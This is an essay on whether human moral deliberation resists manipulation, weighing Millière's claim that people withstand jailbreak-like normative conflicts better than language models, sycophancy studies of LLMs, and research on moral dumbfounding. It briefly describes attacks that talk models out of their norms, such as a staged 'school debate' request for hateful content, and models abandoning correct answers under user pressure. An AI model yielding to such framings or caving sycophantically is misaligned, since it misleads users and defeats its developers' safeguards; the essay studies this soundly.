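# Is Human Moral Deliberation Robust to Manipulation?

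## What it would take for moral deliberation to be robust

Moral deliberation is the conscious weighing of reasons to decide what is right, alone or with others. Jurors do it before reaching a verdict, and so does a family deciding whether an ageing parent should move into a care home. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people do it, including whether someone else can change their conclusions without offering a good reason.

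The question now matters in practice for AI developers, who train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to follow norms such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Some users manage to talk the models out of those norms. In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that people withstand similar tactics better because they can deliberate. If so, developers may have reason to copy human reasoning. But if deliberation gives people little protection, a system that reasoned as they do would probably share the weakness. Research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) gives reason to take this second possibility seriously. It found that arbitrary changes, such as the order of presentation, altered how people, including professional philosophers, thought about moral scenarios.

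### Deliberation, persuasion and manipulation

The same encyclopedia entry describes reasoning as explicit thinking aimed at reaching a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. It discusses a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French. The student had a definite question and had paused long enough to ask for advice, although Sartre told the story to cast doubt on whether reasoning could settle such a question. Much moral behaviour involves no pause. People act on impulse or habit, and in an emergency that may well be the right way to act. Evidence about what people do without thinking is therefore only indirect evidence about deliberation, relevant to how often it happens but much less to how well it works.

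Persuasion is any deliberate attempt to change a judgment or choice through communication. Manipulation influences a person by means other than good reasons, usually without the person noticing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's own scrutiny.

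Suppose a woman is deciding whether her father should keep living with her or move into a care home, and her brother wants him in the home. The brother manipulates her if he keeps telling her that she has become forgetful and should not trust her own judgment, though he knows her memory is fine. If he instead shows her the record of their father's falls and the doctor's full assessment, and she changes her mind after checking both, he has persuaded her without manipulating her. In a disputed case between these two, he shows her the accurate record of falls but doesn't mention the doctor's remark that a stair rail would prevent most of them, because he thinks she would give the remark too much weight.

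In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) argues that conduct like this can be manipulation even though every statement is true. It must meet five conditions: the persuader is trying to convince someone of a thesis, sincerely believes it, knows of some true information that the listener might count against it, and deliberately leaves that information out for fear that it will mislead, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Juries and shoppers can discount what they hear because they know that lawyers argue one side and salespeople want to sell, but a sister talking to her brother about their father expects him to tell her the whole story.

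One could object that every argument leaves something out. Breakey partly agrees, accepting that a speaker who is short of time can fairly lead with the strongest points. Whether the selection is fair or manipulative then depends on the speaker's motives and the listener's expectations, and a transcript may show neither. Experimenters also have difficulty telling fair persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because a participant who changed may have responded to fair arguments, manipulative ones, or both.

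Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposed definitions into three rough groups, and each has trouble with familiar cases. Accounts based on hidden influence fit misdirection but not a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Accounts based on trickery fit Iago's treatment of Othello, but peer pressure can work without creating false beliefs. Accounts based on pressure fit nagging but leave out deception. Defining manipulation as influence other than by good reasons is too broad, because it includes graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, and perhaps a good suit worn to an interview, which few people would call manipulative.

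This breadth matters little for a question about robustness, which depends on whether the judgment moved for a reason that bears on the case, not on whether the influencer did wrong. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and may pick the wording without thinking or to steer the decision. A patient who would consent after one wording and refuse after the other is equally movable in both situations. Experiments with no manipulator, such as those that merely reorder a set of dilemmas, are also relevant because they identify influences that a manipulator could exploit.

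A much more important disagreement among the philosophers is whether manipulation works by bypassing reasoning. If it does, stopping to reason should be a defence against it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a view, which it credits to Massimo Renzo, that manipulators use their targets' rational faculties. The brother's selective record of falls is an example, since it works only because his sister thinks about it. Thinking harder about the falls will not help her much unless she asks what he has left out.

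### The two halves of robustness

A robust judgment stays the same when only irrelevant things change, but it changes in response to relevant reasons. The second requirement is easy to forget.

A man who formed all his moral opinions at twenty and has never revised one would fully meet the first half of the definition, resisting irrelevant pressure, but not the second, responding to relevant reasons. He isn't moved by flattery, guilt or the order in which someone describes a case, but he also isn't moved by learning that a practice he approves of injures people he thought it helped. A researcher who tested him only with irrelevant pressure would record him as the most robust person in the sample. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition with the same two halves to test language models on moral questions.

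Work on chatbots shows that making a model better at resisting pressure can make it worse at responding to evidence. Most of this work uses factual questions, where researchers can check the answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately in four small open models. When a model had answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When a model had answered wrongly, the user supplied a reference note containing real evidence. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B abandoned far fewer of its correct answers, 17.1%, and still corrected 53.7% of its wrong ones. The researchers then trained the models to hold their ground. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at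 which Llama abandoned correct answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell by roughly 50.

Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Much of what looked like good judgment in Opus 5 was therefore reluctance to change its answer for anyone. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had already reported this danger in training experiments, where models trained only to resist persuasion lost the ability to accept correct answers from others.

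People, too, can become more sceptical of true claims as they become more sceptical of false ones. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong various defences against misinformation, including fact-checks and tips for spotting fake news. Afterwards, participants in the United States and Poland believed both false and true claims less. The effects in Hong Kong pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. If the study had asked only about false claims, the defences would have looked successful because the loss of belief in true claims would not have been measured.

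Shapira and colleagues judge whether a change of answer was warranted by the support available at the time, not whether the new answer was correct. For factual questions this is a choice, because the answers could also be checked. Contested moral questions have no answer key, so an observer can judge little except the quality of the reasons, and people disagree about those too. For example, some think it matters morally whether a person in need is a compatriot, and others think it does not. This makes the second half of robustness harder to test than the first, and it may be why experimenters so often vary things that nobody regards as relevant, such as the order of two stories.

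### Measuring an influence, and choosing it

We can measure how far an influence moves people by its swing, which is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of people who make a judgment after being pushed towards it and the share who make it after being pushed away from it. Suppose researchers randomly split a large group in half, then push one half towards approving of an action and the other half away from it. If 60% of the first half and 40% of the second approve, the swing is 20 points.

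Because the groups are random, the 20-point swing means that at least 20% of this group would have answered differently had they received the other push. The true share could be higher, since some people react against pressure and cancel out others who yield to it. A swing compares two opposite pushes, so it will usually be larger than the effect of a single push compared with no push. If 50% would have approved with no push, each push moved approval by only 10 points. If a study records answers on a scale from 0 to 100, the difference between two average ratings is not a swing and can't be compared with one.

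The size of a swing depends heavily on how someone chose the influence. Average-case robustness is robustness against the influences a person typically meets, without anyone having searched for them. Adversarial robustness is robustness against influences selected because they work. For example, there might be a hundred ways to word the same moral question, of which 95 produce a swing of 1 point and five produce a swing of 20. A researcher who picks wordings at random will find an average swing of about 2 points and may reasonably conclude that wording hardly matters, but a campaigner who can test all hundred will use one that produces a swing of 20.

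The distinction is standard in machine learning, where engineers worry about inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a system. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) contrasts ordinary training, which yields good average performance but brittle systems, with training against the worst available alterations, which can be too conservative and reduce accuracy. It proposes an intermediate standard, robustness to most alterations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the three as points on a spectrum.

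Experiments on people fall at various points along a similar spectrum, and it is often hard to say exactly where. A psychologist may test a single wording without searching through hundreds, but choose it on a hunch that it will work, and journals may be more willing to publish the result if it does. Such an experiment cannot establish an upper limit on what a determined manipulator could achieve, because an optimised influence might change people's judgments a lot even if one that nobody optimised changes them only slightly.

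### Four questions to ask of a study

The studies cited for or against human robustness differ too much for a single tally to mean much. Four questions help sort them.

To test whether moral deliberation is robust, a study should measure moral judgments, meaning judgments about right and wrong or virtue and vice. The experiment by Hoes and colleagues was about factual beliefs, and many studies of influence concern purchases or answers to quiz questions. These studies may still be informative, since a person who misjudges the facts will often misjudge the moral case. But someone might be easily swayed about a historical date and hold firm about whether to betray a friend, or the reverse, and we can find out which only by studying moral judgment.

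Studies that give participants only a few seconds, or no reason to think there is anything to decide, do not test deliberation. Room to think can change a result considerably. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a language model cannot finish its reasoning, caving to pressure and correcting a mistake behave like two outcomes of one tendency to change the answer. With enough room to reason, they behave like separate tendencies, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. We would need separate evidence to know whether reflection does the same for people.

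Whether a change in judgment is a failure depends partly on whether the influence behind it was irrelevant to the merits. The order in which two unrelated dilemmas appear is plainly irrelevant, but other influences are harder to classify. Ma and colleagues presented models with the same evidence either as a reference note or as something the user happened to think, and every model corrected itself less often in the second case. That could be a failure, since the content was identical, or it could be sensible, since a reference work is usually more reliable than a stranger's opinion. An instruction from an authority raises the same doubt, because the authority may know something relevant. If the influence carried real information, people who changed their judgment may have been reasoning well.

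The size and duration of an effect both matter. Swings of 3 points and 40 points can both be statistically significant, but they support very different views of human nature. When Hoes and colleagues followed up with their American participants after a week, all the effects had disappeared. An effect that fades in a week may be harmless if it changes only a person's general outlook on life, but influence over a signature, a vote or a bank transfer only has to last until the person acts.

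### Benchmark and target

Human deliberation can serve as a benchmark for AI or as a target, and the two uses need separate answers. Developers use it as a benchmark when they ask whether a system resists manipulation as well as people do. They use it as a target when they try to align the system with the conclusions that human deliberation would reach or, in some proposals, would reach with more information, more time and fewer errors. People could be a poor benchmark and still the right target. A machine may spot forged signatures better than any bank clerk, but the account holder still decides which cheques to sign. The reverse is also possible, since people who are very hard to manipulate may hold values that nobody should copy. A large swing in human judgment lowers the bar that an AI system has to clear when people are the benchmark, but it is a more serious problem when they are the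 target. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) points out that if designers match a system's values to those of society, anyone who manipulates society's values can bias the system as well. A developer who wants to follow public judgment, and finds 60% approval after one attempt to sway people and 40% after another, has to decide which figure to follow, if either.

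## Theories of what moral reasoning does

When a person stops to think about a moral question, the thinking might correct their first reaction or only supply arguments for it. Millière's case for human resilience requires correction to be common, at least when the stakes are high. Two influential theories in psychology, Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model and Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, hold that people who reason alone mostly find arguments for what they already think. The two theories differ over how much other people's arguments can help.

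### Deliberation as a safeguard

*Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* begins with the observation that many attacks on language models deliberately create a normative conflict, a situation in which two norms call for different actions. For example, a user claims to be preparing for a school debate and asks for a speech that defends a hateful position without hedging. To be helpful, the model should write the speech, but to avoid harm, it should refuse. Detecting lies would not resolve the conflict, because it would exist even if the user were telling the truth.

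People face similar tactics in social engineering, where attackers trick them into giving up information or access. In one of Millière's examples, a man with convincing credentials tells an employee that a system failure is keeping him from files he needs before a deadline. She has a duty to help colleagues and to follow security rules, and he succeeds if she puts helping first.

Millière's next premise is that people can settle such conflicts by reasoning, and he explains how with a distinction from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty counts in favour of an action but may give way to a stronger duty. What a person ought to do all things considered depends on weighing all the prima facie duties that apply. Someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise has a prima facie duty to keep the promise, but the duty to prevent the accident is stronger, so all things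 considered they should break it. If the accident would only scratch a car door, the duty to keep the promise might be stronger.

Millière draws on dual-process theory from psychology. It distinguishes Type 1 processes, which are fast, automatic and often emotional, from Type 2 processes, which are slow and reflective. On his account, Type 2 processes monitor first reactions, detect when one clashes with a person's principles, and can override it. The employee may feel an immediate pull to help, then stop to ask what would happen if she refused and whether she could help without breaking the rules. With practice, such reflection also changes her first reactions. He concludes that people are "far more resilient" than language models, which in his view tend to follow whichever norm the prompt makes most prominent.

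Ross's distinction describes how someone could resolve a conflict correctly, but not how often people do. Even perfect weighing doesn't protect against false information. If a con man invents the accident, a careful reasoner will still break the promise, for a reason that would have been good if the accident had happened. The employee's questions may protect her mainly because they lead her to call the man's manager and discover the lie.

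Millière grants that people often fail to deliberate. First reactions can be stubborn, as in moral dumbfounding, where people keep a moral judgment while admitting they cannot give a reason for it. Time pressure, mental overload, distress and concern about how they look to others can prevent people from overriding a first reaction. Social engineers exploit this by doing the target a favour so that refusing feels rude, posing as someone in authority, or provoking fear or guilt. They are more successful against people who are overworked or stressed.

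He also considers the objection that deliberation is not enough to stop these tricks, since people can deliberate and still fall for them. He replies that people fall for them when they don't deliberate adequately, either because they never notice the conflict or because the attacker gets them to follow their first reaction. He adds that training can help and that senior officials who handle national security secrets are "remarkably resilient", but he cites nothing for the claim about officials. Field experiments on phishing (deceptive messages that ask for things like passwords) test the effect of training more directly. However resistant people are, he thinks developers should make AI systems harder to manipulate than people, just as self-driving cars should have fewer accidents than human drivers.

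No measurement supports the comparison between people and models either. Millière cites research on how social engineering works and on how people handle conflicts, but no study that tried the same attacks on people and on models. Instead, he argues that it is "hard to imagine" that humans would fall for the attacks he lists. That may well be true of those attacks, but people who design attacks on models have no reason to make them work on humans. Experiments on people alone can show whether those who deliberate are harder to manipulate than those who don't, but not whether people are harder to manipulate than language models or, if they are, whether deliberation is the reason.

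### Reasoning as a defence of intuition

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that reasoning rarely causes moral judgments directly. Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgment that carries a feeling of good or bad and appears suddenly in the mind, without awareness of the steps that led to it. Reasoning happens in steps, and the reasoner is conscious of at least some of them. Haidt thinks that people asked to justify an intuition act like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

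His model has six links. The first four form its core, and he expects the other two to occur less often. Suppose that Anna and Ben are friends, and that their colleague Robert has read someone else's letters.

1. Intuitive judgment: Anna hears what Robert did and immediately feels that it was wrong.
2. Post hoc reasoning: she looks for arguments to support the judgment she has already made.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she gives Ben her arguments. If they change his mind, they do so by setting off a new intuition in him, such as a flash of sympathy for the owner of the letters, and not by their logic.
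4. Social persuasion: Ben may also come to condemn Robert simply because Anna, whom he likes, has done so.
5. Reasoned judgment: occasionally a person reasons their way to a conclusion against their first intuition, mainly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. A strong intuition may survive underneath what they now say.
6. Private reflection: Ben imagines himself in Robert's position and feels a second, competing intuition. He then goes with the stronger one or uses a principle to choose.

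Haidt and Millière both draw on dual-process theory, and they agree that people can think slowly and reflectively. Millière holds that people use this kind of thinking to check and correct their intuitions, whereas Haidt holds that they mostly use it to justify them. If Haidt is right, a manipulator has little need to stop people from deliberating. It would be enough to produce the right feeling first, because the target would then come up with arguments for it herself.

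Haidt argues in part that earlier researchers had cause and effect the wrong way round. In 1991 Elliot Turiel and two colleagues found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and the researchers took the belief to explain the judgment. Haidt replies that a gut feeling against abortion could just as easily have produced the belief. He and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Whether seeing the act would bother them predicted their judgments better than whether they thought it harmed anyone. But this result is also a correlation, and condemning an act could make it more unpleasant to watch.

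Some experiments show biased reasoning more directly. Charles Lord and colleagues gave research supporting each side of the death penalty debate to students with strong views on the issue. The students accepted the evidence that agreed with them and examined the rest much more critically. In other experiments, people who expected to discuss an issue with a partner shifted their stated view towards the partner's before the conversation began.

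Haidt presents his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of his evidence comes from outside moral judgment. He uses it to describe how people judge and does not recommend that they judge this way, since following moral intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy. He also allows that philosophers may be an exception, as one of the few groups that researchers have found to reason well.

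### Reasoning as argument between people

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, agree that a person thinking alone mostly looks for support for what they already believe, but they doubt that this is a malfunction. People gain a great deal from what others tell them, but speakers sometimes have an interest in misleading them, so listeners need to be cautious. A speaker who cannot win a listener's trust can still offer an argument, and the listener can judge for themselves whether the conclusion follows. Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce and assess such arguments.

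If so, people should be biased when they produce arguments and much better when they assess someone else's. Mercier and Sperber cite a 1979 experiment in which students heard arguments for introducing a comprehensive final-year exam. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed such an exam, and others heard weak ones. Among students who would have to sit the exam, the strong arguments had much more influence than the weak ones.

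Mercier and Sperber's most dramatic evidence comes from groups. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people get it right alone, but in some experiments 80% did when they worked in groups. In transcripts of the discussions, most people gave up their answer only once someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, so Mercier and Sperber reject the suggestion that they were just following the cleverest member of the group.

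Most moral disputes, unlike the card puzzle, have no provable answer. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of Mercier and Sperber's book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), therefore uses a case on which adults agree. Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen told nine-year-olds about John, who smashes six cups by opening a door with no way of knowing they are behind it, and David, who breaks one cup while trying to take some sweets. Most of the children thought John was naughtier. When pairs who disagreed talked it over, they were five times more likely to end up thinking it was David.

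It is less clear that discussion helps when adults disagree. Mercier (2011) argued in *What good is moral reasoning?* that groups can converge on better moral judgments. But he and three co-authors report in a later collection, *Moral Inferences*, that groups discussing a moral dilemma do not consistently converge on any judgment, although a strong argument can change a person's mind on a moral issue. Discussion can also do harm when members of a group already agree, because each adds arguments for the shared view, nobody challenges them, and the group becomes more extreme.

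Mercier and Sperber are nearly as pessimistic about solitary moral reasoning as Haidt. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* describes an experiment from the 1970s in which students chose between two television screens, each with someone already sitting in front of it. One of these people wore metal leg braces. When the screens showed different kinds of comedy, students tended to prefer whichever film let them avoid that person. When both showed the same film, so that students could not use their taste in comedy as an excuse, they avoided the person much less. So people need a reason they can offer, but a weak one may be enough. The chapter also cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal but used his considerable intellect to find arguments against freeing his slaves.

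The two theories disagree about whether moral arguments persuade other people. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* accepts that people often refuse to yield to an argument they cannot answer, but considers this reasonable in many cases. For example, someone who trusts climate scientists may be unable to rebut a well-prepared sceptic on the spot and still sensibly assume that the scientists could. This stubbornness protects people from clever manipulators, but it also makes them less likely to give up false beliefs they learned from experts.

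*Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (Evans, 2011) gives Millière some support against both theories. Evans accepts that people often construct arguments for their intuitions and that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but he maintains that it also came to serve reflective thinking and important decisions.

### Watchfulness against misinformation

Mercier and Sperber have a second reason for thinking that people are hard to fool, one that does not depend on deliberation. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposes that people have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. The paper compares this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but still monitor where others are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. Such vigilance is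 compatible with trust, and Sperber and his colleagues think it makes trust possible.

Some of these mechanisms assess the source, including whether the speaker is competent and means well. Others check the content against what you already believe. If you believe Gil is a doctor and Lucy says he is only 22, you notice that the two don't fit and must doubt either Lucy or your earlier belief. By the age of four, children already expect a dishonest informant to give false information.

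Experiments had suggested that people believe what they hear by default. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", then signaled whether each was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, the participants later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers ran similar experiments with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

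Vigilance has limits, however. Sperber and colleagues concede that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. They also cite a study in which people who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much the same as people with unlimited time did, though such quick impressions are useful only if they are accurate.

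A further gap, more important for moral judgment, is that these mechanisms check for false statements and unreliable speakers, while some influences involve neither. The surgeon can choose between giving a survival rate and a fatality rate without lying, and so can someone who changes the order of two dilemmas. People could therefore be excellent at spotting misinformation and still be easily swayed by wording.

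*How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) describes mechanisms that lead people to check new claims against what they already believe and reject those that clash. This makes it hard to talk someone out of a true belief, but also hard to talk them out of a false one unless the speaker has earned their trust or has a good argument.

### Where the theories disagree

The table shows what each account implies in four situations. Some entries are inferences, since Millière, for instance, does not discuss groups. None of the accounts predicts how large the effects would be.

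| Situation | Deliberation as a safeguard (Millière) | Social intuitionist model (Haidt) | Argumentative theory (Mercier and Sperber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary reflection | Protects people who notice the conflict and have time to weigh it | Rarely changes a judgment, unless the first intuition is weak or a new one arises | Mostly adds support for the first view |
| Group discussion | Should help if someone raises a norm that others had missed | Friends converge, while opponents with strong feelings stay put or move further apart | Helps when members disagree and want the right answer, but makes like-minded groups more extreme |
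| Expertise | Training in spotting conflicts gives strong protection | Helps few people, perhaps philosophers | Gives people better arguments, including better excuses when they think alone |
| One-sided argument | Fails if the listener stops to consider what it plays down | Works if it sets off a new intuition or comes from someone the listener likes | Works if it is strong and fits what the listener believes or comes from a trusted source |

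The theories make sharply different predictions about expertise. Johnson (2011), in *The argumentative theory of reasoning applies to scientists and philosophers, too*, argues that professional reasoners are no exception to the theory. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel found that ethics professors were no more likely than other philosophy professors to vote, answer students' emails or pay their conference fees. This is suggestive, but it concerns their behavior, not how easily someone could change their judgments. A better test would expose experts and lay people to the same irrelevant influence and compare how much their judgments change.

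Each account can also explain away results that seem to contradict it. Haidt can say that someone who seemed to be persuaded by an argument was in fact moved by a new intuition, and Mercier and Sperber can attribute a refusal to change one's mind to trust in absent experts. The risk of this is greatest with Millière's reply that people fall for manipulation when they do not deliberate adequately. If the only sign of inadequate deliberation is that the person gave in, no result could count against this reply. An employee might spend an hour weighing both duties and then hand over the password, and one could still say that she had weighed them badly.

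To test the claim fairly, researchers need a way to tell whether people deliberated that doesn't depend on what they decided. They could, for example, randomly assign half the participants to answer at once and the other half to take plenty of time and write down which norms conflict and what favours each. Suppose an irrelevant push shifts the answers of the first group by 20 points. If it also shifts the second group's answers by about 20 points, and their notes show that they understood the conflict, then they deliberated and it did not protect them. A shift of 30 points in the second group would be worse for Millière's claim, because it would suggest that the push worked through their reasoning. A shift of 5 points would support the claim, provided that people in that group were still willing to change their minds when given a good reason.

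## Interviews in which people cannot justify their judgment

If people reason mainly to defend judgments they already hold, then refuting all their arguments should leave them still holding those judgments but unable to justify them. Haidt and two colleagues described this state, called moral dumbfounding, in 2000. Researchers still disagree about how common it is and whether it is real.

### The original interviews

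For *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. The lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding* quote the researchers' descriptions of five tasks. One, the Heinz dilemma, asks whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers expected it to produce ordinary reasoning and used it for comparison.

Two other stories described acts that most people find shocking, but were written so that nobody gets hurt. In one, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In the other, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. In the last two tasks, the interviewer dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked students to drink the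 juice, and offered them two dollars to sign a paper selling their soul. The paper included a note that it was not a binding contract.

The interviewer asked for a judgment and then argued against whatever reason the student gave. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe the interviews about the incest story. Students said that the couple might have a deformed child, that other people might be offended, or that the relationship would suffer. Each time, the interviewer replied that the story had ruled this out. If a student called the act disgusting, the interviewer replied that this did not make it wrong. Students fidgeted and laughed nervously as they kept looking for new arguments and realising that they did not work.

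The researchers looked for two main signs of dumbfounding, unsupported declarations such as "It's just wrong to do that!" and outright admissions that the student could not explain the judgment. Both were rarest in the Heinz dilemma and significantly more common in the incest story. The share of students who said that Julie and Mark's act was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. The remaining 68% includes everyone who still disapproved, even any who still had a reason, though some later papers treat it as the dumbfounding rate. Haidt told The Believer, a magazine, that some students were "comfortably dumbfounded" and said with full poise that the act was just wrong.

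The study was small, and Lund University issued it as a 29-page departmental report, but no peer-reviewed journal published it. McHugh (2018), in the thesis *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!”*, notes that it had been the only direct evidence for dumbfounding, although it had shaped several theories of moral judgment, including Haidt's social intuitionist model. The theorists argued that if a judgment rested on reasons, people would give it up when they lost those reasons.

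### Whether the students believed the story

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have reasons for their judgment. They might not have believed that the act was harmless, or they might have thought that breaking the taboo was wrong even if it hurt no one.

To check the first possibility, they asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (an average rating of 83). They did not believe that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

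The researchers then ran their own version of the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. These students chose reasons from a printed list of possible harms and could add others. The interviewer then went through the siblings' precautions and concluded that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 students who heard this changed their verdict, but 17 withdrew at least one reason. Of the 21 who disapproved, 15 chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong.

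Most of these students counted as dumbfounded under the original standard. But at the end of the interview, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Six could not explain why they had withdrawn them. Most of the others said they had felt pressured or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

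In a third study, Royzman and his co-authors tried to count how many people were really dumbfounded. Of 53 students, 36 said that Julie and Mark's act was not OK. Four weeks later, the researchers asked the students whether they believed the act was harmless and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody is harmed. Only 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless norm-breaking was acceptable. The researchers argued that the other 39 had a reason to condemn the act and so could not be dumbfounded.

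Four of the 14 had condemned it anyway. In follow-up interviews, one of them changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third said he had only meant to report what society thinks. The fourth kept his judgment and could not reconcile it with his other answers. He was the only dumbfounded person in the sample, a rate of about 2%.

The other ten of the 14 had no reason to condemn the siblings and did not, whereas 32 of the 39 students who had a reason did. We would expect this pattern if moral judgments follow reasons, but also if people condemn first and then come to believe in a harm that fits. Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have inferred the harm from the wrongness, but they answer that a sincere belief still gives a person a reason, wherever it came from. That is a fair point about the definition of dumbfounding, but it does not show that the reasons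 produced the judgments, which is what Haidt denied.

### Risk as a reason

*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) suggests that someone who believes every detail of the story can still object that Julie and Mark took a risk, because they could not have known beforehand that everything would turn out well. People similarly condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because the driver could have killed someone. Telling a student that no harm occurred does not answer the objection to the risk.

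In Stanley and colleagues' first experiment, 238 Americans read about two cousins who have sex and about the woman who eats human flesh. Participants who saw a greater risk of harm judged the acts more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibalism. In a second experiment, however, disgust predicted judgments of the cousins better than risk did, with a correlation of 0.80 against 0.61. Royzman and colleagues, by contrast, had found that disgust no longer predicted condemnation of the siblings once they took into account whether a student believed the relationship would survive. The difference may come from how the teams measured disgust. Royzman's team asked about nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, while Stanley's asked people how disgusted they felt, and some people may use that word to express disapproval.

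Stanley and colleagues also drew participants' attention to harms that could have happened but did not, because correlations cannot show whether perceived risk causes the judgment. Participants then judged the acts more severely. This is better evidence that a reason influences these judgments. It also suggests a way to manipulate people's judgments, since someone who wants an act condemned can dwell on what might have gone wrong and leave out how unlikely it was.

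### Whether an endorsed reason is the real one

A group led by Cillian McHugh has defended the existence of dumbfounding. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the interviews and developed a computer version. After reading several counterarguments, participants see a defence of the act and are asked how it could be wrong. They can answer that nothing is wrong with it, that it is wrong and they can give a valid reason, or that it is wrong but they can't think of a reason. The researchers count the last answer as dumbfounding. In two samples, 20% and 16% of people gave it. Including people who offered only an unsupported declaration raises the rates to 32% and 24%.

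In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), the same group objected to how Royzman and his co-authors had excluded participants. Suppose a man turns down a swim because changing and drying off is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded anyway, and the man replies, "Exactly!" He has endorsed the crowds as a reason, but they had nothing to do with his decision. Similarly, a participant who agrees that incest might damage a relationship may have condemned the siblings for some other reason, or for none.

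McHugh and colleagues therefore attributed a judgment to a reason only if the participant had both endorsed the reason and mentioned it in their own words. In two of their three studies, a participant who gave a reason based on harm also had to apply the principle consistently by objecting to boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. The table shows how many people gave the dumbfounded answer to the Julie and Mark story, out of those who remained after each set of exclusions.

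| Who remains in the count | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| People who endorsed neither a harm reason nor a norm reason (the rule of Royzman and colleagues) | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| People who did not both endorse and mention a reason | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| The same, but a harm reason counts only if applied consistently | not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

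McHugh's group has a good argument that endorsing a reason is too weak a test on its own. In the largest study, 66 of the 125 people who said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did had endorsed a reason that was supposed to explain why people condemn it.

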